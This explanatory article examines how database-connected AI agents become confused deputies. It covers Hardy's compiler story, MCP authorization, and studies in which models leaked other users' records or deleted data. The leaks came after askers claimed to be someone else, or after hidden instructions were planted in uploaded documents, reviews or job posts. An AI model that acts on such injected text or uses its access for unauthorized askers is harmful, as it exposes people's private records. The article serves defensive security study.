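# AI agents with database access as confused deputies: how records leak to unauthorized askers

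## What is a confused deputy, and why can a database agent become one?

A confused deputy is a program led into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them. The term dates from 1988 and comes from shared-computer security. It has come back into use because companies now connect language models to databases of customers, patients and accounts. An employee types a question in plain language, and the software fetches the records and answers in text. The software often has access to far more records than the employee is allowed to see. If it answers from everything it can read, it shows the employee records that company rules bar them from seeing.

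### The parts of a database agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one small piece (a token) at a time. An agent is a language model in software that lets it call tools, such as a database query, and act on the results. The model produces a structured request, known as a tool call, for instance to look up one customer's orders. The surrounding software, not the model, executes the request and adds the result to the text the model works from. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, counts both reads and writes among the calls that need permission, and reads are the ones that matter for leaks.

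The database has its own access rules. Role-based access control (RBAC) grants permissions to roles, such as nurse or sales analyst, and assigns people to those roles. Row-level security limits which rows each user can read, whatever the query says. Both work only if the database can identify the person asking, but software usually connects through a service account, a login that belongs to the software itself. The software's users often share this account, and its rights are broader than any one user's. When an agent logs in this way, the database applies its rules to the service account. Surapani and colleagues note that a check placed at the resource often identifies only the holder of the credential, which here is the agent, not the person who typed the question.

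Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. It is direct if the asker types it, and indirect if it appears in other material the model reads, such as an email or a comment field in a database.

### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (1988) contains what its author, Norm Hardy, called a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory named SYSX. Any user could run the compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output.

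The staff also wanted statistics on which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler write these to a file called STAT in its home directory, SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in that directory. SYSX also held BILL, the file containing the company's billing information.

Then a user learned the name BILL and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system opened the file because the compiler held a license for SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the company's billing information.

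It is hard to identify a check that failed, because the system never checked whether the user was allowed to write to BILL. The user was allowed to run the compiler and name an output file, and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. The operating system checked the permissions of the program making the request, as it always did, and got the correct answer. The user's own permissions played no part in that request.

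Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found that none worked. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but people had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to files there, and the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing only BILL would protect one sensitive file among several, and someone would have to amend the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The debugging code was correct until the staff added the license for an unrelated purpose. The same can happen with a database. A query tool does no harm while only the payroll office uses it, but starts to leak records when someone connects a company-wide assistant to the same login.

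Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. Some of its authority came from the user who ran it and some from its license, and it had no way to specify which it was using for a given write.

### Ambient authority, least privilege and capabilities

The compiler's license is an example of ambient authority, permission that applies to everything a program does, without the program having to specify on whose behalf it acts. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that a program exercises but does not select, and compares it to a building whose doors have no keys and open for anyone who is allowed through. Similarly, every query made through a service account runs with all of the account's rights, and nothing in the query records whom it is for.

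One response is the principle of least privilege, under which every program runs with only the permissions its task requires. Tymshare had ignored it, since the compiler needed to write only one file but could write to a whole directory. A license for STAT alone would have protected the other files, but Hardy points out that STAT needed protection too. A user could still have named it as the debugging file and wiped out the statistics. The principle helps even less with a database agent that answers questions for a whole company under one login, because the agent needs access to at least everything that any of its askers may see.

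Tymshare's repair was a new system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could now ask to open the debugging file with the user's authority, and that request would correctly fail for BILL. But some programs soon turned out to need more than two authorities, and programs also needed authority over things other than files.

Hardy came to prefer capabilities to the more familiar access lists. An access list records who may use a resource. When a program names the resource, the system checks whether the program is on the list. A capability is a reference that identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for STAT, and the user would give it another for the output file. A user with no right to BILL would have no capability for it to pass on, and so could not direct the output there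 just by knowing its name.

Miller and colleagues explain why this helps. With access lists, the name of a resource and the permission to use it take separate paths through the system. They meet again inside the deputy, which then applies one party's permission to a resource that another party picked. A capability keeps the two together. The paper is careful about how much follows: getting rid of ambient authority makes it possible to write a deputy that no one can confuse, and does not guarantee it. A program that holds several keys and tries each until one fits can still open the wrong door for the wrong person. (Hardy reported that capability systems usually came out smaller than the access-list systems they replaced. His company had built one, so he was not a neutral judge.)

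### The formal condition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, turn the idea into a condition that one can check. Let R be the set of all permissions, each written as a pair: who has access, and to what. An agent acting for a logged-in user reaches some resource. It is a confused deputy if

(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R.

In one example, an employee asks an agent to show all employees' salaries. The employee has no access to the human-resources database, but the agent does because it also performs administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query for the employee, it becomes a confused deputy, because it uses its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it.

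The employee in this example has logged in and been correctly identified, so better identity checks would not help. A filter that inspects only the text of the request could not distinguish it from a legitimate one, because the head of payroll might send the same sentence as part of their ordinary work.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) gives a similar definition but explicitly requires that the deputy act because of the user's request. Siu and colleagues convey this only in the text around their definition. Without this requirement, an agent that reads the salary table every night for the payroll run would count as a confused deputy for every employee without access to that table.

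The model itself does not perform the missing check on whether the asker is allowed to access the requested records. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them.

 

Surapani and colleagues treat a model's decision to call a tool as a proposal that some other part of the system must allow or reject. Often no other part does this. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, read the public code of three toolkits for building agents (LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit). All three let a developer limit which tools the model can call, but by default none checked whether a particular call with its particular values was permissible before running it. Developers can add such a check. The audit covered fixed versions of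 the code and no live service, so it shows what a developer gets without extra work but is little evidence of how any given company has set up its system.

### The unauthorized asker and the planted text

In the salary example, the asker is an employee who should not get the data, though they may be curious rather than malicious. The asker can also be a program. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an agent that lacks a permission and passes its request to an agent that has it. The second agent accepts the request as legitimate.

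A third party can also cause a leak when the asker is honest. Suppose an agent summarizes customers' emails for a support worker, and one email contains text that gets the agent to send customer data to an outside address. If the support worker is authorized to see that data, the pair (user, resource) is in R and the condition above does not hold. Siu and colleagues classify this as indirect prompt injection, which they define as a case where the instruction came from a source that the system has not authenticated and the resulting action does not serve the user's task.

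Other papers also call this a confused deputy. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) reserves the term for an agent that has the authority it uses but uses it in a way nobody intended. *DelegateGuard* (2026) applies it to an agent that holds only authority derived from its user and exercises it for another party. *Silent Egress* (2026) distinguishes the classical deputy, which is confused about whom it serves, from the injected agent, which is confused about what its user meant. The broad definition covers all these cases if whoever wrote the planted text takes the place of Hardy's user, since that person has no right to the records and the agent, which does, acts as that person wished.

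| | Unauthorized asker | Planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harmful instruction | The person or program asking | A third party, through material the agent reads |
| Asker's right to the records | None | Often full |
| What a check has to establish | Whether the asker has permission | Whether the action serves the asker's task |
| Effect of giving the agent only the asker's permissions | Closes the gap | Limits the loss to what the asker can see |

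The difference in the third row matters most in practice. Ordinary software can look up whether an action is permitted, but deciding whether it serves a task requires a judgment about meaning. Siu and colleagues warn that a language model used as a judge may not make that judgment consistently when someone is trying to fool it.

### The NCSC's "inherently confusable" deputy

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took up the term in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, argues that security staff are wrong to compare the two attacks. In an SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's input into a query written in SQL, the standard database query language, and the database executes part of that input as a command. Developers can stop this with a parameterized query, which sends the command and the input separately so that the database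 engine can never interpret the input as a command.

That repair works because the engine treats instructions and data differently. A language model predicts the next token in a sequence and has no such separation built in. Developers can train a model to prioritize certain instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan for suspicious passages, but David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it. The comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be fixed just as completely, which may never be possible.

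The article proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead. Engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a model they can only make an attack less likely or less harmful, and they should plan as though an attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. The article favors safeguards that do not rely on a model, and it cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, the model's privileges should drop to that party's.

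Official advice since then has been similar. In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced joint guidance with the NSA and the agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain on AI agents. TechInformed reports that the guidance includes a confused deputy scenario and warns about agents with too many privileges. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the NCSC urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls in August.

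### How much of the old repair still works

The Tymshare repairs show that the NCSC article draws too sharp a contrast between a deputy that engineers can repair and one that they cannot. The article overstates both how fully the first can be repaired and how little can be done about the second.

Switching hats fails with a model because it depends on the deputy choosing the right authority for each action. A compiler's fixed code can do that every time, but a model's choice varies with the text it has read, some of which an attacker may have written. An operator who instructs a model to respect each asker's access rights is relying on the model to make this choice correctly.

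The capability repair required much less of the deputy, because the user supplied the permission along with the request. A database agent can work the same way. If the software around the model opens the database connection with the employee's own rights, the database will not return the salary rows, whatever query the model writes. The model is as easy to mislead as before, but the employee gains nothing by misleading it. This repairs the confused deputy problem for unauthorized askers, provided the permissions are right. David C's advice to drop privileges is consistent with this, so the disagreement is mostly with the article's broader wording.

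Software outside the model has to pick the credential. Gallo shows that the problem returns when a program holds several sources of authority and may use any of them for any request. An agent that stores many users' tokens and tries them until one works would have the same problem as Miller's ring of keys. The check also has to come before the records reach the model. Mellafe Zuvic built a gate that compares each tool call with a policy the operator has written in advance. It blocked a payment to an attacker's account that LangChain's default code carried out, and it blocked all 48 attempts to bypass it. But the gate does not constrain the text an agent returns to its user, so a database agent can still leak records in its answers.

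Planted text is a harder problem, and even the classical confused deputy was harder to protect than the NCSC article implies. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they believed to be the first formal definition of a program free of such attacks. For every resource the attacker cares about, either the attacker cannot affect what ends up in it, or the attacker could have written the same thing there directly. They proved that capabilities do not guarantee this in general. Capabilities stop an attacker who names the target, as Hardy's user did, but not one who only influences what the deputy writes to a resource it already holds. To rule out those attacks with capabilities alone, they had to restrict programs so severely that the language became useless for almost all practical purposes.

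An agent that reads planted text is in much the same position. It already has legitimate access to the honest user's records, and the attacker only has to influence what it does with them. The proofs concern writing to resources, so applying them to leaked records is an analogy. Rajani and colleagues prevent every attack in their model by tracking where each value came from, including indirect influences, and refusing to let low-trust values affect high-trust resources. Language models lack that tracking, and Siu and colleagues list determining which inputs led a model to a given action as an open problem.

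A cruder version, which amounts to the Willison and Bista rule, is to treat everything the model does after reading a stranger's text as influenced by that text, and to withdraw any privilege the stranger should not have. In the support example, an agent that has just read a customer's email could no longer open other customers' records, even when the support worker has the right to see them and needs them to answer.

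## How does a plain-language question become a database query?

A system can limit an agent to the asker's permissions only if some component has a reliable record of who is asking when the query runs. Several pieces of software handle a question between login and answer, and often only the first and last have that record.

In an invented example, a clinic's website lets patients ask a chat assistant about their records. Ana is patient 1024 and Ben is patient 1042. The assistant reaches the clinic's database through one service account, which can read every patient's row because the assistant serves every patient. Ana is allowed to see only her own row.

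Ana asks the assistant for the latest blood test result for patient 1042, but she has swapped two digits of her own patient number. The assistant replies with Ben's result. Nobody attacked the system, and each program did what its developers built it to do.

### From login to answer

Ana signs in with a password, and the clinic's web application checks it and opens a session for patient 1024. This step is authentication, which establishes who someone is. Surapani and colleagues separate it from authorization, which decides whether to allow a particular request. The web application now has Ana's identity and could look up what she is allowed to see.

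Next, the application assembles the prompt, the text the model works from. It contains the clinic's instructions, Ana's question and a description of the database, which the model needs to write a query. In that description, developers put table names, column names, the relationships between tables and perhaps some sample rows, according to *Considering NL2SQL?* (2026), a Microsoft article by the program manager Jerry Nixon. In a clinic, the sample rows would be patient records. A developer who copied real ones into the prompt would give every asker a chance to see them before any query ran.

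The developer may also add Ana's name and patient number to the prompt, with an instruction to discuss only her records. The session held her number as a value that ordinary code had verified and could compare with other values, but in the prompt the number is only part of the text the model reads, and models do not always follow such written instructions.

The model then writes a query, which might look like this:

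```
SELECT test_date, result FROM blood_tests
WHERE patient_id = 1042
ORDER BY test_date DESC LIMIT 1;
```

This query fetches the date and result of patient 1042's newest blood test and correctly translates what Ana typed. Real agents often take more steps. In the sequence that LangChain's documentation describes, the agent picks the relevant tables, fetches their structure and writes a query. A model then checks the query for common mistakes, and the agent runs it. If the database reports an error, the agent corrects the query and tries again until it works. These steps only check whether the SQL is right, so Ana's query would pass.

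The agent software now sends the query to the database through the service account, and here Ana's identity drops out. The database checks whether the service account may read the table of blood tests, finds that it may, and returns Ben's row. Neither the query nor the connection mentions Ana. (A guide by Oracle, the database company, describes how to carry the user's identity into the database instead, so that the same query returns different rows to different people.)

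LangChain's documentation warns developers to keep the connection's permissions as narrow as the agent's needs allow. Such least-privilege permissions could keep the assistant away from payroll data, but not from Ben's row, which it needs when Ben asks.

The agent software receives Ben's row and adds it to the text the model reads, so the model can repeat it in this answer or later in the conversation. The model writes a sentence giving the date and the result, and the web application displays it to Ana. The application still has Ana's identity, but the sentence contains no patient number that code could compare with hers. The row had none either, because the query fetched only a date and a result.

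A one-line check comparing 1042 with 1024 would have caught the mistake. But one number was in the session and the other was in the query, and no program brought them together.

In larger systems, the asker's identity can be lost at more points. Surapani and colleagues describe a chain from the human user to the organization that operates the agent, then the main agent, any sub-agents and finally the tool. A sub-agent may have its own credentials, memory and hidden instructions. If the clinic's assistant passed a laboratory question to a specialist agent with a separate login, that agent might receive the question without any record of who asked it.

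### Free SQL and fixed tools

The clinic's assistant uses text-to-SQL, which translates a plain-language question into SQL. The model writes whatever query seems to fit, and a general-purpose tool runs it. Supabase, a company that hosts databases, gives agents one such tool, called `execute_sql`. The tool is attractive because it lets people ask questions that no developer foresaw. A clinic manager could ask, for example, how many patients missed appointments in each month of last year.

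That range also makes the queries hard to check. Microsoft's article points out that a model may write different queries for the same question, so developers can test only some of the queries it might produce. Asking users to approve each query would require them to be experts in both SQL and the clinic's data. The article promotes Microsoft's own alternative and focuses more on wrong answers than on leaks, but both objections apply to any agent that writes free-form SQL.

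The usual alternative is a set of fixed tools, such as `get_record(patient_number)`. A developer writes the query in advance and leaves a gap for the patient number, and the model supplies only that number. Microsoft's product falls between the two designs. The model names a table-like "entity", some columns and a filter, and ordinary code builds the SQL from these the same way each time.

Fixed tools limit what a single call can fetch. If `get_record` is the assistant's only tool, no wording of the question will make it return the whole patient list at once. But fixed tools don't catch Ana's mistake. The model still puts 1042 in the gap, and the tool returns Ben's record. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe a documented case with the same structure. A public chatbot took order numbers from customers' messages and passed them to a lookup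 function, which never checked whether the order belonged to the person asking. The chatbot gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses.

Web developers knew this flaw long before language models. They call it insecure direct object reference, and it occurs when a site fetches whatever record a request identifies without checking whose it is. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that the model usually provides a new way to reach such a weakness rather than creating it. That seems right for the clinic, since an ordinary web form that asked for a patient number and didn't check ownership would have shown Ana the same result.

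Roles do not solve the problem either. Microsoft's product shows an agent only the entities, fields and operations that the current role may use, which would keep a patient away from the payroll table. But Ana and Ben both have the patient role, and permission to read patient records does not specify which patient's records each of them may read.

A developer can instead prevent the model from choosing the number. Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* describes "authenticated parameters", whose values come from the user's login token, a credential issued at sign-in. The clinic's software would then insert 1024 no matter what Ana typed.

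| | Free SQL | Fixed tool, number from the model | Fixed tool, number from the login |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model supplies | A whole query | One patient number | No patient number |
| What askers can find out | Almost anything in the data | What developers foresaw | What developers foresaw, about themselves |
| What Ana's mistyped request returns | Ben's result | Ben's result | Ana's result |
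| What a permission check must examine | Which rows the query would return | One number | Nothing further about the patient |

The last column works for patients, who each have one record, but not for a nurse who may open only the records of the forty patients on her ward. For her, the model has to choose a patient number, and something has to check that she may open that patient's record.

### What MCP standardizes

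The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools and data sources. When its maintainers released a new version in July 2026, they reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An application such as the clinic's assistant contains an MCP client, which exchanges messages with an MCP server that operates the database.

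Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies the messages for listing and using tools. The client sends `tools/list`, and the server returns each tool's name and description, with a schema for the arguments it accepts. To use a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. The protocol is designed to let the model choose tools itself, based on the question and the descriptions. If a schema requires the patient number to be a whole number, 1042 meets that requirement.

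Whoever builds the server must decide whether the caller may have the record. The specification requires servers to "implement proper access controls" but does not define them. It also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. That helps when planted text has misled the model, since an honest user may notice a strange request. In the clinic, however, Ana would be the one approving the call, and her approval does not give her the permission she lacks.

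A server that keeps something between calls, such as a shopping cart, gives the client an identifier for it. The specification calls this identifier "a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's authorization each time the identifier comes back. A patient number likewise identifies a record without authorizing the caller to read it. In *MCP in production*, written for the Agentic AI Foundation, Kearns (2026) explains that the check is needed because a shared tool server acts for many callers with its own credentials, which puts it in the confused deputy's position.

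A Model Context Protocol (MCP) request can include the client's identity, but this is only the application's name and version. Ana's identity has to be sent separately, in an access token. In the version before the July release, MCP's authorization rules made these tokens optional and covered only the connection between client and server. They also barred the server from passing tokens on to other systems, so that a token meant for one service could not be used to access another. The server therefore needs a different credential for the database, and a service account is the easy choice. Ana's identity may then not reach the database, even if her token identifies her correctly to the MCP server.

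Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, measured how often MCP servers fail to tie permission to the caller. They analyzed the code of 6,137 servers and ran some of the tools where the code alone was inconclusive. They judged 2,846 servers (46.4%) insecure. Some of these never checked permission, some checked once and then accepted any later caller, and some checked only some calls. They judged 53.1% of the database and storage servers secure.

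These figures are a poor guide to how many companies leak records. Most of the projects were small, with 50 or fewer stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a server that a developer runs only for herself exposes little by reusing her permission. But a server could pass the test and still leak a record in the example of Ana and Ben, if it checked Ana's token on every call, found it valid, and returned the row for 1042.

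### Choosing tools and authorizing calls

An operator limits what an agent can do, no matter who is asking, by choosing its tools and the database it connects to. Mellafe Zuvic calls this capability gating, using "capability" in the everyday sense, not Hardy's. Per-call authorization checks, outside the model, whether a specific asker is allowed a specific tool call with the values it contains.

Supabase lets an operator restrict an agent to one project, to certain groups of tools, and to read-only queries. It recommends the read-only setting by default, which prevents an agent from deleting or altering data. None of these restrictions would have blocked the query that fetched Ben's result, because it only read data, in the right project, through a permitted tool.

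MCP has similar controls. A server may show each caller only the tools that the caller's permissions cover. Since July, the name of the tool also travels in a header, a label on the outside of the message, so that a gateway can allow or refuse a call without reading the rest. A gateway that sees only `get_record` has no way to distinguish a request for 1024 from a request for 1042. (Developers can copy arguments into headers too, but the specification advises against doing this with personal data, because intermediate systems can read it.)

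Mellafe Zuvic's audit from June 2026 traced what three toolkits do once the model has produced a tool call. LangChain's code finds the tool by the name the model gave, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. Developers can attach code that observes the call, but its response does not block the call. They can also require a person to approve the call. LlamaIndex confirms that a tool of that name exists and passes it the model's arguments. If there is no such tool, it reports this to the model and does not treat it as a security event. The Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payments service, adds a list of permitted actions and a key with limited scope. Within those limits, it forwards the amounts and customer identifiers the model supplies. Stripe's remote service may make further checks, which the audit did not cover.

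These defaults matter more if models often make calls they should not. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which the agent read text that called for an unauthorized action and presented it as part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60.3% of the time and the 15 flagship models 18.9%. Individual models ranged from GPT-4o mini, which attempted it every time, to a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never did, though some other flagships had high rates. The study gives no confidence interval for the gap between the groups, and its suggestion that companies would use the cheaper models for high-volume work is inferred from their price.

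The wording of the planted text also affected how often models attempted the action. In separate paired trials, Mistral Large attempted it 2.7% of the time when the instruction was crude and 45.9% when it looked like part of the task. For GLM-4.7, the rate rose from 28.3% to 100%. Latam-GPT's rate in Spanish fell from 24% to 4%, which may reflect real resistance or just trouble producing correctly formatted calls. All the paired trials used one author's single-exchange scenarios, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

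The test environment blocked every real effect, so the study's rates count attempts rather than breaches. The study also dealt with payments, refunds and other actions more than with reading records, so its rates do not estimate how often a database agent would leak. They apply even less to Ana, because no planted text misled her model. Her model translated an honest question, and a flagship model with no information about who was asking would have had no reason to do otherwise.

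Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate blocks calls that use a tool the operator has not listed, give a restricted argument a value the operator has not listed for it, or make a payment above a ceiling. For actions that could do harm if repeated, it can require a trusted key that guards against running them twice. It also blocks the call if the check itself hits an error. No model takes part in the decision, and none of the policy may come from a model's output, because text that corrupted the call could otherwise corrupt the policy too.

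ScopeGate blocked all 48 bypass attempts that Mellafe Zuvic had prepared in advance. These attempts did expose a bug in an early version, which accepted a payment whose amount was not a number. In an adaptive test, an attacking model had 40 tries at getting past the check and saw the reason for each refusal. It produced an unauthorized call in 29 of them, and ScopeGate blocked all 29. In a control test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate requests. Since ScopeGate is a short piece of fixed code, these results are more like those of a software test than an estimate of how often it would fail in use. Mellafe Zuvic built both the check and the tests, and does not claim that the results prove ScopeGate unbeatable.

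The clinic could not adopt ScopeGate's rules unchanged. A payment agent that serves one merchant can use the same list of permitted accounts in every conversation, but the clinic's list of permitted patient numbers would have to contain only 1024 when Ana asks and only 1042 when Ben does. ScopeGate's published procedure compares arguments with the operator's lists and does not look up the asker, so the clinic would have to build a list for each session from the login. For a nurse, it would also need a list of the ward's patients, which someone would have to keep up to date.

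A check on `get_record` only has to compare one number with a list of permitted numbers. With free SQL, the only argument is the query itself, and a list of permitted queries would remove the flexibility that made free SQL attractive. The check would instead have to work out which rows each new query returns and whether the asker may see them. The database already finds the rows whenever it runs a query, but it can check whether the asker may see them only if it receives the asker's identity.

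## Can an unauthorized person get records just by asking?

If Ana had typed Ben's patient number on purpose, the assistant would still have given her his test result. She would not have needed to know SQL or word her request cleverly.

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to discuss only the logged-in patient's records. But if Ana writes that she is Ben, or that Ben asked her to check for him, the model has to weigh a claim it can't verify against that instruction. A receptionist could ask to see identification, but the model can only get more text from Ana unless a developer has given it another way to check.

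### The prompt-to-SQL experiments

A group in Lisbon carried out what it describes as the first study of such attacks on databases. The group uses the term "prompt-to-SQL injection" for an input that leads a model to produce a harmful database query. Its preprint, *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023), reports attacks on chatbots built with LangChain. The version presented at the software engineering conference ICSE, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), added tests of existing applications.

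The group built a small job-listing website with a chatbot. Its database had one table of job postings and one of registered users, with their email addresses and phone numbers. The chatbot's connection could read every table and run any SQL command, so the model was the only safeguard. The group concedes in the preprint that this set-up is naive, but it let them measure how much protection a model provides by itself. The attacker was an ordinary visitor with a web browser who had not seen the source code or the structure of the database. Not knowing the structure was a small obstacle, since neither LangChain nor LlamaIndex had measures to stop the model from describing the tables to anyone who asked.

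With LangChain's default instructions, a visitor could ask in plain English for everything in the users table and get it. This worked in all 20 attempts, both with a chatbot that ran one query per question and with an agent that could run several. Plain requests to change a record or delete a table also worked every time. The instructions covered how to write good SQL but not who may see what, so the visitor had not broken or evaded any rule.

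Pedro and colleagues then changed LangChain so that the prompt included the logged-in user's ID, and they instructed the model to return only that user's data. In the preprint's example, a plain question about another user's email address now failed. The model wrote a query for rows that belonged to both users at once, and the database returned nothing because no such row exists.

The rule stopped working when the asker claimed to be the other user. The model left out the condition that limited the query to the logged-in user, and this attack also succeeded on every attempt. The prompt contained both the correct ID, taken from the login, and the false claim, and the model acted on the claim. The researchers expected stricter wording to stop more attacks, but knew of no way to write a prompt that provably withstands every input.

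Two of the seven attacks in the study read other people's data. Three changed or deleted data through direct requests, one of them despite a rule against it, and two used text planted in a job posting.

The group repeated the attacks on seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and the rule about reading failed on all of them. GPT-4 was the most resistant and broke the rule only when the prompts were more elaborate. All seven models date from 2023 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence of how often a current model would break it.

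For the ICSE version, the group also hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications, with at most three hours for each. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 combinations of application, model and attack that they could test. None of the 23 involved getting past a rule about whose data a user may read, because none of the applications had such a rule. That may be reasonable in a tool for a single analyst who is allowed to see the whole database. One application, Dataherald, blocked changes to the database in its own code, so the analysts could not carry out attacks on it that depended on changing data.

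### Four defenses and their cost

The defense most relevant to leaks is query rewriting. Ordinary code inspects the query the model has written and replaces each mention of a protected table with a smaller query that selects only the asker's rows. Applied to the clinic, it would turn Ana's request for Ben's result into something like this:

```
SELECT test_date, result FROM (
  SELECT * FROM blood_tests WHERE patient_id = 1024
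) AS own_rows
WHERE patient_id = 1042
ORDER BY test_date DESC LIMIT 1;
```

The inner query selects only Ana's rows, so the outer query finds none for patient 1042. Claiming to be someone else doesn't help Ana, because the number 1024 comes from her login and the model can't change it. However, the developer has to list every sensitive table and its condition, and any table missing from the list is unprotected. The code also has to recognize a protected table however the model refers to it. The preprint does not prove that the rewriting is sound, leaving that to future work.

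Query checking allows only commands that read data, so it prevents deletions and alterations but would have allowed Ana's query. In the preprint, the group had used a read-only database role for the same purpose. They left it out of the later version because developers have to set it up in the database rather than in LangChain, not because it was ineffective. They also objected in the preprint that database permissions apply only to whole tables, but row-level security, which they didn't test in either version, applies to individual rows.

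Another defense, data preloading, puts the asker's own data into the prompt before the first question, so the model doesn't need to query for it. This suits small amounts of data, since longer prompts cost more and take longer to process. Preloading blocked both read attacks in the tests. But in the group's design, the model still queries the database if it finds the preloaded data insufficient. Preloading therefore seems to be a firm barrier only if the developer also removes the chatbot's access to the table.

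The last defense is a second model that checks query results for planted instructions before the main model receives them. It flagged 99.55% of 1,120 malicious texts and none of 150 harmless results. Many of the malicious texts were machine-written variants of the analysts' attacks. This defense doesn't stop a dishonest asker from getting Ben's blood test, because the test contains no planted instructions.

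| Defense | Unauthorized reading by the asker | Unauthorized changes by the asker | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query rewriting | Blocked for listed tables | Not blocked | 1.87 milliseconds |
| Data preloading | Blocked in the tests | Not blocked | 0.7 milliseconds, plus longer prompts |
| Query checking | Not blocked | Blocked | 0.7 milliseconds |
| Read-only database role (preprint only) | Not blocked | Blocked | Negligible |
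| Second model as guard | Not blocked | Not blocked | About 0.43 seconds |

In the preprint's tests, the two defenses that kept askers away from other people's rows added at most a few thousandths of a second, while the original chatbot took between 1.6 and 5.2 seconds to answer a question. Computing time is therefore a poor reason to leave them out. The larger burden is probably deciding who may see which rows and writing those rules correctly for every table, which the tests did not measure.

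### What changed with newer models

In a later magazine article, *Words Become SQL*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) observed that assistants still often hold broad database credentials. They found few public reports of customer databases destroyed in this way, which they thought was likely due to limited disclosure and the novelty of these systems. They regarded GPT-4's greater resistance as incidental and thought developers shouldn't depend on it.

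Models have become more resistant since then. In an August 2026 study, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried techniques similar to the Lisbon group's on newer models without success. They did not try to refine the techniques because they were studying something else.

Their own experiment used TicketOracle, a test website about concerts. Its assistant had one tool, which fetched whatever web address the model supplied. The site also had an administrative page with users' phone numbers and addresses. Outsiders could not open this page, but software running on the same server could, including the assistant. Only its location protected the page, so the assistant had ambient authority over it. The experiment used web requests instead of SQL, but the asker, like Ana, had no access to the records and was talking to a program that did.

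The pair tested seven models in April 2026, with ten trials for each type of attack. When the prompt contained no rule about which addresses the assistant could fetch, the models differed widely:

| Model | Trials in which the asker obtained the user records |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 10 of 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0 of 10 |
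| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |

The ten trials ran in a single conversation, so an early refusal or success may have influenced the later ones. A model that refused one kind of request also did not always refuse another. GPT-oss never disclosed the records, but it made an unauthorized change, such as deleting a user, in all ten trials of a different attack.

The researchers then added a list of permitted addresses to the prompt, with an instruction to refuse all others. Every direct attack now failed on all seven models. This written rule worked much better than the Lisbon group's, but it was also easier to apply because the model only had to compare an address with a list, not judge who was asking.

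Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian still call such a rule a guardrail, not a security boundary, because its reliability depends on the model. When the attack came through a planted review instead of the chat, the same rule stopped it on six models but failed on Llama 3.3 in all ten trials. Without the rule, that attack had worked on Llama only six times. An operator who switches to a cheaper model could lose the protection even with the same prompt.

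Better models also help mainly with requests that look wrong. The public chatbot that gave out other customers' delivery addresses had received questions that any customer might ask about their own order. (The order numbers also followed a predictable pattern, so an asker could go through them one after another.)

### A stricter instruction in a medical assistant

Quarkslab, a security company, built a demonstration that closely resembles the clinic example. A patient logs in to a website and chats with a medical assistant, which has a tool that fetches a patient's history by patient number. The first version of the prompt described the assistant's role and the tool but set no limits. When the logged-in patient gave another patient's number and asked for that history, the assistant supplied it.

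The company then added one sentence to the prompt restricting the assistant to the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. A developer who tested only that request might have concluded that the leak was closed.

The patient next uploaded a document with a hidden instruction that described the other patient's history as necessary for the task, and the assistant again disclosed the records. This was indirect prompt injection, but the patient asking had also supplied the document, so a dishonest asker can use either a direct request or an uploaded document.

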